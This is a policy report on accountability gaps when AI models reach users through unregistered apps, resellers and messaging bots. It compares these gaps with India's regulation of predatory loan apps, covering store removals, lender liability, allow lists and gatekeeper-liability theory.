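# Who can be held responsible when AI models reach users through unregistered apps and messaging bots

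## How AI models and loan apps reach users through intermediaries

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on which other companies build products. The company that trains it, called the model developer, usually sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model over the internet and receive its answer. Each customer holds an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill.

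Many people who use these models never deal with the model developer. They use a wrapper or a messaging bot instead. A wrapper is an app or website that passes requests to someone else's model under its own name. A messaging bot, as used here, is an automated account on a service such as Telegram or WhatsApp that replies with a model's text. The person or firm that runs the wrapper or bot is the operator. Some operators get their access from a reseller, a business that buys access to a model through its own accounts and sells it on.

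Many operators are ordinary companies with an address and a tax number, but some operators and resellers are informal intermediaries, with no verifiable legal identity, no registration, and no agreement that binds them in practice. When one of their products helps a user write a scam or gives a parent dangerous medical advice, it is hard to say who should be held responsible and often harder to find them.

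Since 2019, India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries have tried to rein in predatory loan apps, which offer small, short-term personal loans by phone. The owners of these apps were often as hard to trace as the operators of unregistered AI apps and bots, and regulators used much the same tools that are now available for AI. How much their experience applies to AI depends on how similar the two businesses are.

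### One message through a bot

Suppose someone opens Telegram, finds a bot that advertises free medical advice, and types a question about a child's fever.

The message goes first to Telegram's servers. Telegram holds the key to ordinary chats, which lack end-to-end encryption, and could technically read them, according to the consumer-technology site Gizmochina. Telegram also has the user's phone number, because every personal account needs one. Telegram's *Bots*, the company's introduction for developers, describes a bot as a special account that needs no phone number and connects to its owner's server. The owner sets it up by messaging another bot, BotFather, which issues a token, a line of text that gives full control to anyone who has it. A bot can therefore change hands when one person sends another the token, and its users would have no way of noticing.

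Telegram next passes the question to the operator's server. In a private chat the bot receives every message, according to Telegram's *Bots FAQ*. The server then builds a request for the model containing the question, instructions that the user never sees, and usually the earlier part of the conversation. The instructions might tell the model to answer as a paediatrician called Dr Amina, keep replies short, and recommend a particular brand of syrup. The server attaches an API key and sends the request.

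If the operator has its own account with the model developer, the request goes directly to the developer. If it uses a reseller, the request goes through the reseller first. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reseller's software checks the operator's credential, picks one of several accounts that the reseller holds with model developers, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, and records the usage for billing. The software ends the operator's encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the full conversation is readable on the reseller's machine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of shadow APIs (resellers that claim to serve a named model through undisclosed sources), lists high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions as reasons resellers exist.

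A reseller can change the instructions, swap in a different model or edit the answer, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Some of these changes are routine, such as converting one request format into another, but the customer normally can't inspect what the reseller sent upstream. Resellers can also buy from other resellers, in which case a bad answer may show that something went wrong but not which reseller caused it.

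The model developer matches the key to an account, runs the model, charges the account and sends the answer back along the same route. Dr Amina replies a few seconds later.

| Party | User's identity | Conversation | Hidden instructions | Payment | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own | Own side of the chat | No | What they pay | Only their own use |
| Messaging platform (Telegram) | Phone number and account | Yes, in ordinary chats | No | Purchases made on the platform | The bot, its owner's account, the user's account |
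| Operator | Account name, plus whatever the user types | Yes | Writes them | Users' payments and its own model bill | The bot, or any single user |
| Reseller, if there is one | Only what the text gives away | Yes, and can alter it | Yes, and can alter them | Operator's payments and its own model bill | The operator's access |
| Model developer | Only what the text gives away, unless the operator adds an identifier | Yes, as it arrives | Yes, as they arrive | Payments from the account holder | The account and its keys |

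Telegram knows who the user is but cannot see the bot's hidden instructions. The model developer can read those instructions and the user's question but can identify only the account holder, so a thousand parents using the bot look like one customer. If a reseller is involved, the account does not belong to Dr Amina's operator. Closing it may not take the bot offline, since Xie and colleagues describe reseller software that moves traffic to another account in the pool when one fails.

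A WhatsApp bot uses a phone number. The official way to run one is through a business account with Meta, WhatsApp's owner, which changed its business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026.

When a wrapper runs as a phone app, the intermediary is an app store instead of a messaging platform, and the store doesn't carry the conversation. Apple or Google handles the download and perhaps a subscription payment, while the chat goes from the phone to the operator's server. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic of 444 iPhone apps with working language-model features and found that 355 sent requests through such a server. Another 60 sent requests directly from the phone to the model developer. This skips the operator's server, but it can expose the operator's API key to anyone who intercepts the traffic, who can then use it to send requests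 in the operator's name.

### How many wrappers and bots there are

Nobody has a good count of the apps through which AI models reach users. Gao and colleagues searched the US App Store in October 2025 for model names and phrases such as "AI chatbot", and found 5,619 apps after removing duplicates. Student testers tried a random sample of 1,092. The team dropped 426 that the testers could not download, open or use without paying or clearing some other barrier, and another 222 that showed no language-model feature, which left 444. Scaling up to all 5,619 suggests that at least 2,300 apps in that store have a free, working language-model feature, or roughly 3,700 if the apps the testers couldn't get into resembled the others. Both figures are rough, and the search would have missed any app that doesn't advertise its AI.

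*Appification in the Age of AI* (van der Vlist and Weltevrede, 2025) collects app studies research by a University of Amsterdam team that ran AI-related searches in Apple's and Google's app stores. Each search returned at most 50 results, so the team could see which apps the stores put in front of people but not how large the market was. Prominent names included Codeway, a Turkish company with more than sixty AI products, and Poe, which lets users pick among models from several developers in one app, as a number of lesser-known chatbot apps also do. The team also gathered 84,913 custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT that users publish in OpenAI's own store. OpenAI hosts these itself, so their makers need neither a server nor an API key.

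Telegram says its platform has more than 10 million bots, but that total includes games, shops and file converters, and the company gives no figure for bots that run on a foundation model.

Sensor Tower, an app-market research firm, reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini took nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. All other assistants, including wrappers, shared the rest. But *Appification in the Age of AI* (van der Vlist and Weltevrede, 2026) cites market data from January 2025 in which "ChatGPT Copycats" ranked among the top categories of consumer AI app by revenue. The time figure also leaves out photo editors, companion apps and bots inside messaging services, where much of the misuse that worries people takes place.

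None of these sources separates operators with a verifiable identity from those without one, so the informal share of the market is unknown. Codeway and many of its competitors are registered companies.

### How a loan app works, and how it harms

Loan apps lend small sums, often a few tens of dollars, without requiring a branch visit or a credit history. The borrower installs the app, photographs an identity card, enters a bank or mobile-money account number, and can have the money within minutes. Predatory lenders deduct their fee before paying out the loan, so someone who borrows 5,000 rupees might receive 3,500 and owe the full 5,000 a week later.

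During installation the app asks for permission to read the phone's contacts, and often its photos, messages and location as well. Predatory lenders use the contact list in place of collateral, though a lender can claim that the data helps it judge who will repay. The loan is unsecured and too small to sue over, and the lender may have had no right to make it, so the courts are little help. The lender can instead press for repayment by calling people on the list, such as the borrower's mother.

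After the due date, and sometimes before it, collection agents call or message the borrower's relatives, friends and employers. They say the borrower is a thief and demand that the family pay. Some agents paste the borrower's face onto nude pictures and send them, or threaten to send them, to the borrower's contacts. This pressure works largely because it falls on people who never agreed to anything. Many borrowers take a loan from a second app to pay off the first, and then have two sets of agents pursuing them.

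Several firms may be involved in a single loan app: the company named in the store listing, a licensed finance company whose name the app uses, a payment firm that moves the money, and a call centre that threatens borrowers. A borrower who wants to complain has much the same difficulty as Dr Amina's patient.

### Four kinds of measure

Model developers first rely on contracts to control how their models are used. A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model. The policy binds the account holder, whom the developer expects to make sure everyone further down the chain complies. If a reseller holds the account, the operator of the app or bot may never have seen the policy.

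A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Apple and Google are gatekeepers because they review apps before listing them and can remove them afterwards. Regulators of loan apps have tried to strengthen this control with allow lists, which are official lists of approved apps or firms that a store checks before it admits a lender. Messaging platforms can also act as gatekeepers for bots.

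Model developers monitor use by scanning the requests that arrive through the API, mostly with automated filters, and suspending accounts that break the rules. This does not depend on the operator's honesty, but it does require recognising misuse in text with little context. A question about fever medicine looks the same whether it comes from a nurse, a worried parent or a bot posing as a doctor. The nearest equivalent for loan apps is monitoring by banks or payment firms for suspicious transactions.

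Under licensing, the state bans an activity for anyone without a permit. The regulator learns each licence holder's name and address and can revoke the licence. The main concern here is operators who never apply. The regulator has no such information about them and no licence to revoke, so it relies on app stores, banks or model developers to turn them away.

### Where the comparison holds, and where it may not

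Both kinds of product are easy to launch. Telegram's BotFather tool sets up a bot in one short chat, though the owner still has to program the server. For apps, van der Vlist and Weltevrede's 2026 volume describes tools that let people generate working software with little or no formal programming knowledge. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports that nearly 600,000 new apps of all kinds reached Apple's App Store in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, and that another 235,800 arrived in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on the same quarter of 2025. Tilley thinks AI coding tools are the likely cause.

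Because loan apps and wrappers cost little to launch, their owners can cheaply relaunch them after a removal, with a new name and icon but the same server. The owners can hide behind a shell company or a stranger's identity papers, and a bot's owner can hide behind just a token.

They also depend on a few large suppliers, which makes gatekeeping look promising. Loan apps need an app store and a payment system. For wrappers, *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) examined 149 Android apps with public source code and found OpenAI's models in 111 and Google's in 41, with some apps using more than one vendor. No other vendor appeared in more than seven. The concentration is striking, though the sample is small and early, and hobby projects probably make up much of it. But operators can often switch from one of these suppliers to another by changing a few lines of code, so they depend on the group more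 than on any single supplier.

Loan apps and AI wrappers differ most in how money moves. A lender has to pay out the loan and collect the repayment, and each transfer goes through a bank or mobile-money account that somebody opened. A wrapper can be free or funded by advertising. A Telegram bot can charge in Stars, the platform's in-app currency, and its owner can collect the proceeds in Toncoin, a cryptocurrency. Investigators therefore have far less of a money trail to follow.

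Permissions are a second gap. A predatory lender needs access to the borrower's contact list, and Google or Apple can refuse it, which removes the threat without anyone having to find the lender. A wrapper needs only what the user chooses to type, so there is no phone permission that would disable a bad wrapper and leave a good one running.

A wrapper can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the operator runs it on rented hardware, the model's developer is not part of the chain and cannot monitor traffic or enforce a usage policy by closing an account. Four of the 149 Android apps already ran on a local model.

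Borrowers and their relatives know which loan app is harassing them, and their complaints have driven much of the enforcement. But a user who asks a bot for a scam script has good reason not to report it. Nudify apps use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people, who may never learn which app was used.

AI models are easier to oversee than loan apps in one respect. No large company listens in when a loan app's collection agent phones a borrower's mother. But when an operator uses a commercial model, every question, answer and hidden instruction passes through the model developer's own computers, and the developer can cut off the account the same day.

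## Theory: when making an intermediary answerable stops misuse

A model developer can close an account and an app store can delete a listing, but neither wrote the scam or posed as a doctor. Whether the law should punish them for failing to act is an old question, which also arises with accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud and with employers who hire people without the right to work. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined a strategy he called gatekeeper liability, which penalises private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

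### Four conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper

Kraakman did not think that everyone able to stop misconduct should have a duty to stop it. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried over to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. The gatekeeper lacks sufficient private reasons to refuse its help.
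3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper that has to police its customers becomes harder for all of them to deal with.

App stores and model developers have some reason to act even when no law requires it, because scandals embarrass them. But a store that takes a share of subscriptions also earns money from a bad wrapper, as does a model developer that charges per request.

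The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet online. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people swap copyrighted files. Zittrain argues that the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software. Newer file-sharing networks often had no central website or service that a court could shut down. An operator that switches to an open-weight model similarly escapes the model developer's control.

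Gatekeepers also differ in how closely they know the people they let through. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test, from chaperones, who watch over a client through a long relationship. An app store that checks lenders against an allow list is a bouncer. The check is easy to run, but its accuracy depends on the list. A model developer that scans traffic is trying to be a chaperone, but it is badly placed to do so. Unlike an accountant, who knows the client's business, the developer may have thousands of pages of a bot's conversations and no idea who runs it.

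### Defendants who vanish or have no money

Kraakman's first condition, that direct penalties fail, may hold for small businesses, even though fines deter many others. Steven Shavell (1986) showed why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way.

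In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the harm if one happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. But a party with assets *y* smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is indifferent to risk and liable for every accident it causes, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough it takes none. It may also enter a business that it would have avoided if it faced the full cost.

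The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing. Because care removes liability instead of only slightly lowering the chance of it, even some parties that couldn't pay for the full harm will take care. This might help with a careless health bot. It does little about a nudify app or a lender that depends on harassment, because proper care would mean giving up the business.

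A defendant who cannot pay ("judgment proof") poses a different problem from one who is never caught (a "disappearing defendant"). Earlier writers used the two terms as synonyms, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. An informal intermediary can be both, and remedies for one problem may do nothing for the other. For example, Shavell considers compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements, but an operator that nobody can find can ignore both.

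Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to third parties connected with the wrongdoer. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the third party has assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. Apple, Google and the large model developers easily have enough assets, but it is doubtful that they can control what the wrongdoer does.

### What removal costs an operator

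Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app earns its operator $3,000 a week after costs. Each week the store has a 10% chance of removing it, and after a removal the operator needs one week and $500 to return under another name. The app survives for ten weeks on average, so a full cycle takes eleven weeks and earns $30,000 minus $500. That is about $2,680 a week, 11% less than with no enforcement, so an operator without a more profitable alternative will continue.

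| Change to the example | Average weekly income | Cut in income |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2,680 | 11% |
| A spare app is already listed, so the operator loses no time | $2,950 | 2% |
| The weekly chance of removal rises to 50% | $1,830 | 39% |
| The store removes the app at the end of every week | $1,250 | 58% |
| Returning takes ten weeks | $1,480 | 51% |
| Returning costs $10,000 | $1,820 | 39% |

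The operator still makes a profit even if it is removed every week. Making it wait ten weeks to return reduces its income almost as much as weekly removal, and probably takes less work than catching every copy within days.

If a regulator instead imposes a fine at the same 10% weekly chance and can collect it, the expected cost per week is a tenth of the fine, which exceeds $3,000 only when the fine is above $30,000. If investigators can identify only one in five of the operators they catch, the required fine rises to $150,000. An operator that owns just $8,000 can lose at most $8,000 to a fine of any size, or $800 a week on average even if investigators identify it every time. That is less than $3,000, so the operator will pay when it must and keep going.

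The example leaves out some of the losses that removal can cause. A relaunched app may lose its ratings, its place in search results and many of its users. The example also ignores what else the operator could do. An operator who could earn $2,700 a week from lawful work would quit, since that is more than the example's $2,680. Enforcement that only slightly reduces a committed operator's income may still push out people who were only mildly tempted.

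### Many hands, some of them without names

Suppose a child is harmed after a parent follows advice from Dr Amina, the Telegram bot. The model developer supplied a general tool, the reseller passed on text, and Telegram carried messages, so each can blame the others.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. On the usual criteria, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) argues that these criteria assign responsibility in more cases than people assume. After an oil spill, for example, Thompson would ask who was responsible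 for a specific failure, such as skipping the usual safety checks on the well, instead of for the whole spill. He also argues that executives can't plead ignorance of a kind of fault common enough for any competent official to expect. By the same reasoning, a model developer that has already shut down a hundred bots posing as doctors would have a poor excuse for being surprised by the next one.

Where this still leaves no one to blame for the full harm, Thompson suggests naming an overseer in advance, so that if things go wrong again, everyone knows whose job it was to prevent it. India's rule that licensed lenders answer for their agents follows this pattern. But Thompson wrote about organisations whose members have names and offices, and one of the parties involved in Dr Amina is anonymous.

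*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) brought the problem to AI. It adds the "accountability horizon", the limit on how far along the chain any one party can see, and notes that firms can choose which jurisdiction's rules they face when the chain crosses borders. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the horizon to the hidden instructions that firms add to a model, and argues that each firm can see only its own. That claim is too strong for a simple wrapper, because the model developer receives the wrapper's instructions with every request, but it describes the user's position well, and often the operator's.

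Limited visibility is only part of the problem. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often regarded questions about harm as outside their power or responsibility. Their work was divided into modules, with other people handling the next stage.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Dr Amina's operator ranks highest on all four, but that helps little if nobody can find it. The next candidates are the model developer, which can read the conversation and cut off the account, and the reseller, which may be the only party that knows who pays for the operator's access. US regulators have already held a company further up the chain responsible in a similar way. According to *Recourse, Repair,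 Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission fined a telephone carrier $1 million over AI-generated robocalls.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, go further, arguing that supplier licensing, certification of models and incident reporting should play a larger part than audits of the companies that use an API. They have little faith in terms of service, which they say people rarely read and companies rarely monitor, let alone enforce. Licensing suppliers is attractive when a few model developers supply thousands of operators. But they don't spell out what a licence would require, and their worked example is a security system that a public agency buys through an integrator, where every party is known. A licence would reach Dr Amina only if it obliged both developers and resellers to find out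 who their customers are.

### The case against gatekeeper duties

A gatekeeper that must pay for every bad customer it admits will refuse many good ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model developer makes $20 from a typical small account and would owe $10,000 if the holder turned out to be running a scam. If one applicant in 400 is a scammer and the developer can't tell which, it does best to reject all 400, since together they would bring in only $8,000. The developer doesn't bear the losses of the 399 honest applicants. If each of them would have gained $100 from access, the refusals destroy about $40,000 of value to avoid $10,000 of harm. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani for the argument that strict liability for online gatekeepers deters too much.

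The usual reply is to make the gatekeeper liable only when it is at fault. Under American defamation law, for example, booksellers are liable for a libellous book only if they knew or had reason to know that it was libellous. A model developer might similarly be liable only if it ignored a complaint or skipped a required check. This removes most of the incentive to refuse honest customers, but it depends on someone noticing and reporting the harm, which is a weak point with nudify apps.

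Fault rules can also backfire by discouraging monitoring. In 1991 the online service CompuServe won a defamation case because the court believed it did not screen what subscribers uploaded. Four years later another court held its rival Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard because Prodigy did screen its message boards. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress then passed a law overriding the ruling. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw 2010) describes the law as protecting services whether they leave content up or take it down. A duty that fell only on model developers who monitor their traffic would give them the same reason to stop monitoring.

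Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements can shut out parties with few assets who ought to be allowed to operate. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but are so rare that the expected loss is about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. The same might happen to a small, honest developer, such as a two-person company with a harmless homework app. Laidlaw proposes scaling websites' duties to their influence, so that a man blogging about his family doesn't carry the same burden as the BBC. That is sensible for websites, but an informal operator is small too, and it looks newer and smaller each time it relaunches under a new name. An exemption for small apps would need some way to identify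 the same owner coming back.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators press large firms to inspect the companies they deal with and punish violations. This helps underfunded regulators, but he warns that a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Laidlaw criticizes Kraakman's approach for treating the people gatekeepers control only as sources of misconduct and neglecting their rights. An operator whose API key is revoked by mistake may have no court to go to. But Apple, Google and the model developers already hold this power under their own terms. A law that imposed duties on them could at least require them to give reasons and allow appeals.

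Gatekeepers may also do the job badly on purpose. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists familiar weaknesses of gatekeepers in company law. They may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, and they depend on income from the clients they police. An app store could collect documents from every developer without checking them and still have complete records to show a regulator.

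### What each measure would need

A usage policy deters an account holder only if the model developer can find them and they have something to lose, whether money or an account that is hard to replace. It should therefore work fairly well on a registered company such as Codeway, but have almost no effect on an operator that buys access from a reseller, unless the reseller passes on the terms and enforces them.

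Gatekeeping by app stores and messaging platforms works only if removed developers find it slow or expensive to return, and if other routes to users are much worse than the one the gatekeeper controls. If the arithmetic above is roughly right, the same people will probably release new apps after each round of mass removals, while allow lists that demand hard-to-forge documents will probably do better. But an allow list checks who a lender is, not how its collectors treat a borrower's family. Some approved lenders will therefore probably keep misbehaving, and some unapproved apps will probably use an approved firm's name.

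Monitoring by model developers should catch openly criminal or bulk requests much more often than a plausible fake doctor. To deter operators, it must also lead to account closures that are a real loss to them. Operators who lose access will probably return through new accounts, resellers or other models unless the developer verifies identity well enough to recognise them.

Licensing works only if honest firms gain something by applying and unlicensed firms lose something by staying out. Identifiable companies should register fairly quickly, but the register will affect other operators only to the extent that gatekeepers check it. Licensing model suppliers instead would require fewer inspectors, but it would fail wherever operators can easily get a model from a supplier outside the regulator's reach.

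Shavell suspected that a combination of policies would work better than any single one, since each has flaws. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises the older literature for assuming that only one gatekeeper acts on each deal. How much additional gatekeepers help depends on whether they stop different bad operators. Suppose an app store, a payment firm and a model developer each stop half of the bad operators. If their checks are independent, one bad operator in eight gets past all three. If all three rely on the same registration certificate, and the same half of the operators can forge it, half get through, as they would with only one check.

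## Enforcement records: removing illegal loan apps in India

India has used store rules, lender liability, an allow list and blocking orders against illegal loan apps since 2019, and its ministers regularly have to answer questions about these measures in parliament. Their replies, the rules and Google's statements about its store are good sources on what the authorities ordered and when, but much weaker sources on what happened to borrowers.

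### Google moves before the regulator

In 2019 Google banned payday loans from its Play Store worldwide. A loan app could stay only if borrowers had at least 60 days to repay in full. This rule is easy to check because the repayment period appears in the app's description, but a lender can write 180 days there and demand the money after seven.

Enforcement was inconsistent at first. Google took down four Indian apps for offering short-term loans, according to Inc42's *Google Removes 4 Indian Loan Apps From Play Store Over Short-Term Loans*, and let one return after it withdrew a 30-day loan. Other apps offering such loans reportedly stayed up. Inc42's *Google Removes Five Rogue Indian Digital Lending Apps From Play Store* reports that Google removed five more apps, with names similar to those of real lenders, after they had been in the store for over three months. One borrower who had complained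 of harassment died by suicide.

As more deaths and police cases came to light, Google reviewed the whole category of loan apps. Google vice president Frey (2021) wrote in *Protecting against harmful financial services products* that the company had reviewed hundreds of apps flagged by users and government agencies. It had removed those that broke its rules and asked the developers of the rest to prove that they complied with local law. Android Central's *Google cracks down on payday loan apps in India* reported that developers had five days to do so. Gadgets 360 reported 100 or more removals in ten days, and soon afterwards Inc42's *India's Digital Lenders Take On Google Play Store Over Loan App Crackdown* reported over 500, though neither figure is an official count.

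Lenders complained that Google was acting as a "super regulator" and demanding details that India's central bank did not. One member of their trade association pointed out that the affected apps offered loans of 7 to 14 days, which Google's 60-day rule excluded. Lenders also claimed that Google had blocked legitimate lenders while leaving up apps with no licensed lender behind them. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Google did lack the information to do much better. It could enforce its own rule, but there was no public list of which apps belonged to licensed lenders.

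### The working group's count

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, set up a working group on 13 January 2021, the day before Google's statement. In its *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending*, the group counted about 1,100 loan apps available to Indian Android users across 81 app stores and judged about 600 of them illegal. A public complaints portal received 2,562 complaints about loan apps between January 2020 and March 2021.

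Google can remove illegal apps from only one of the 81 stores. In the report's survey of licensed lenders, 62 of 75 finance companies did some digital lending, compared with 28 of 76 banks. Finance companies are therefore the licence holders most likely to have an app, and an impostor would most plausibly use their names.

The group also recommended a law to ban unregulated lending, according to Lele's *Google removes over 2,000 personal loan apps since Jan on safety concerns*. In March 2026, members of parliament asked which legal provisions could penalise illegal loan apps. The finance ministry's reply, which TaxGuru's *Growing Menace of Illegal Loan Apps* (2026) reproduces, covered central bank guidelines and powers to block apps but did not mention a law banning unregulated lending.

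### Lenders answer for their agents

Many loan apps belong to firms that a licensed lender pays to find borrowers, assess them or collect debts. The working group called such a firm a lending service provider and defined it as the lender's agent. The group also said the lender must be able to show that it, not the agent, takes day-to-day responsibility for the work.

The Reserve Bank turned this into rules on 2 September 2022, which India's Ministry of Finance summarised for parliament in *Fraudulent Loan Apps* (2023). A licensed lender must make sure that its agents, and any app it or they use, follow the rules. Before the contract is signed, it must give the borrower a standard fact sheet showing the full yearly cost of the loan. Agents may not charge borrowers, so the lender has to pay them. The loan and the repayments must move directly between the lender's bank account and the borrower's.

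If a finance company hires a call centre to collect its debts and the call centre threatens a borrower's mother, the Reserve Bank doesn't have to find the caller. It can act against the finance company, which has an address and a licence it could lose, and the finance company can stop paying the call centre. This is close to Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a third party.

The 2022 rules' ban on agents' fees also covers the charge that predatory apps deduct before paying out a loan. A deduction by the agent is a breach whatever the agent calls it, and the lender must include its own charges in the loan's yearly cost.

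But the duty depends on inspection, and the central bank checks lenders' compliance on a sample basis, according to TaxHeal's *Government and RBI Strengthen Measures Against Fraudulent Loan Apps*, a copy of an official release. The duty also covers only agents who work for a licensed lender. An app that lends its owner's money without a licence has no principal responsible for it. A 2023 parliamentary question asked what the government would do about rules that bound banks and finance companies but left fraudulent apps largely unchecked. The minister's answer relied on Google and a list of legal apps.

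Like the licensed lender, a model developer supplies something the operator cannot do without and can withdraw it. But lenders hire their agents, usually a manageable number, whereas a developer's customers sign up on their own in very large numbers.

### From licence papers to an allow list

While the central bank wrote its rules, Google was already requiring documents from loan app developers. According to Benzinga, anyone publishing a loan app in India had to submit a copy of a Reserve Bank licence or declare that they only arranged loans for licensed lenders. The name on the developer account had to match the registered business name. In 2022 Google also required arrangers to name each partner lender in the app's description and link to a page on the lender's website that listed the arranger as an agent.

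The link was the most useful part because it required some sign of agreement from the lender, but scammers could fake it. In *Inside Illegal Loan Apps*, Babu Lal, an Indian campaigner who tracks fake loan apps, told Bhattacharjee that scammers copied the details of real finance companies from public company records and built one-page websites around them. Many small finance companies have no website, so a reviewer has nothing to compare the fake with.

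Google also prohibited loan apps worldwide from reading a phone's contacts or photos, which gave lenders leverage over borrowers. The prohibition helps only if Google knows that an app offers loans. CYFIRMA's *PlayCloak* (2026) describes an app listed as a packing aid for travellers, with over 500,000 downloads, that offered loans to users in India and collected their contacts.

By August 2022, Google had removed over 2,000 loan apps in India that year, more than half of the category. Saikat Mitra, its head of trust and safety for the region, told Lele that the store scanned each app but that the crimes took place outside it, "in the real world". Mitra also said there were dozens of good loan apps for every bad one, which is hard to reconcile with removing more than half of them. He said Indonesia had been easier because its government had a list of certified apps.

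India's Reserve Bank compiled a list of 442 apps that its licensed lenders used and sent it to the IT ministry in a letter in October 2022 and an email in January 2023. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024), the IT ministry passed the list to Google, and Google changed its policy to admit only apps from licensed lenders or their partners.

Around the same time, the IT ministry blocked 94 loan apps by emergency order and then asked their operators for documents proving the apps were legal, according to Northeast Herald's *Govt asks blocked loan apps to furnish documents*. This sequence suggests that the government was unsure which apps on its list were lawful.

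### What the directory checks

The list of 442 apps covered a single point in time, and the public could not consult it. On 8 May 2025 the central bank issued the Digital Lending Directions, which consolidated its earlier rules and replaced the list with a standing public directory. Lenders had until 15 June to report their apps through the central bank's data portal, and the directory was due online by 1 July.

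From 30 October 2025, a new loan app needed an entry in the directory, as well as a licensed lender, to get into the Play Store in India. Google's *Personal Loans in India* gave apps already in the store until 28 January 2026 to get an entry. A firm that only arranges loans also needs one, which Google tells it to get through its partner lenders or by contacting the Reserve Bank.

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) said the directory has the limited purpose of helping customers check an app's claim to be linked to a licensed lender. The directory publishes the data that lenders submit "as is", without further validation, and updates automatically whenever a lender adds or deletes an app. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025), however, described it as a government list of "approved" apps.

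So a listing shows that somebody with access to a lender's reporting account entered the app. This is still better than the licence declaration, because an impostor could copy a licence or build a fake website without the real company knowing, but it needs the company's cooperation, carelessness or login to get into the directory. A lender that reports an app also publicly links itself to the app, which makes it harder to deny responsibility later for what the app's collectors do. Most of the directory's force comes from the 2022 rules on agents.

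The directory does little about a small finance company that is willing to lend its name to anyone who pays. The company can report the app truthfully and Google can find the entry, but no one has to look at how the app treats borrowers. In Kraakman's terms, the directory makes Google a better bouncer. The Indian government has also been pushing app stores to act as chaperones. According to the finance ministry's reply of March 2026, the government told them to strengthen their checks before listing loan apps and to keep analysing how the apps behave afterwards. The reply included no findings from that analysis.

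A similar register of AI apps would have the same strengths and gaps, but it would be harder to build. The Reserve Bank could start from the licensed lenders, who already reported to it, whereas nobody holds an equivalent list of the companies that may supply a model to a bot.

### Following the money

A loan leaves a trail through the banking system even when the lender's name is false, and India has used it in three ways.

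The first is the rule that money must pass directly between lender and borrower. A collection firm breaks it by asking for repayment into its own account, or through a payment gateway (a company that routes online payments) to anyone other than the lender. A bank or gateway could in principle notice this, but only if it knows that the payment is a loan repayment, and a small transfer between two individuals' accounts looks like any other.

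Investigators can also pursue the companies. ThePrint reported that the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, opened several cases against lending firms allegedly under Chinese ownership and attached assets worth more than 2 billion rupees (roughly $25 million), which freezes them while the cases proceed. An official told the outlet that investigators had evidence of how the apps were created and who funded them. Telangana Today's *Government blocks 87 illegal loan lending apps under IT Act* (2025) reports that the corporate affairs minister told parliament in December 2025 that the ministry also acts against loan-app companies that break company law.

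Freezing 2 billion rupees hurts someone, while deleting an app listing may not. It is much less clear whether the freeze hurt the apps' owners. A foreign owner may leave nothing within reach of the authorities except assets held by an Indian company, and the figure for attachments does not show how many people were convicted.

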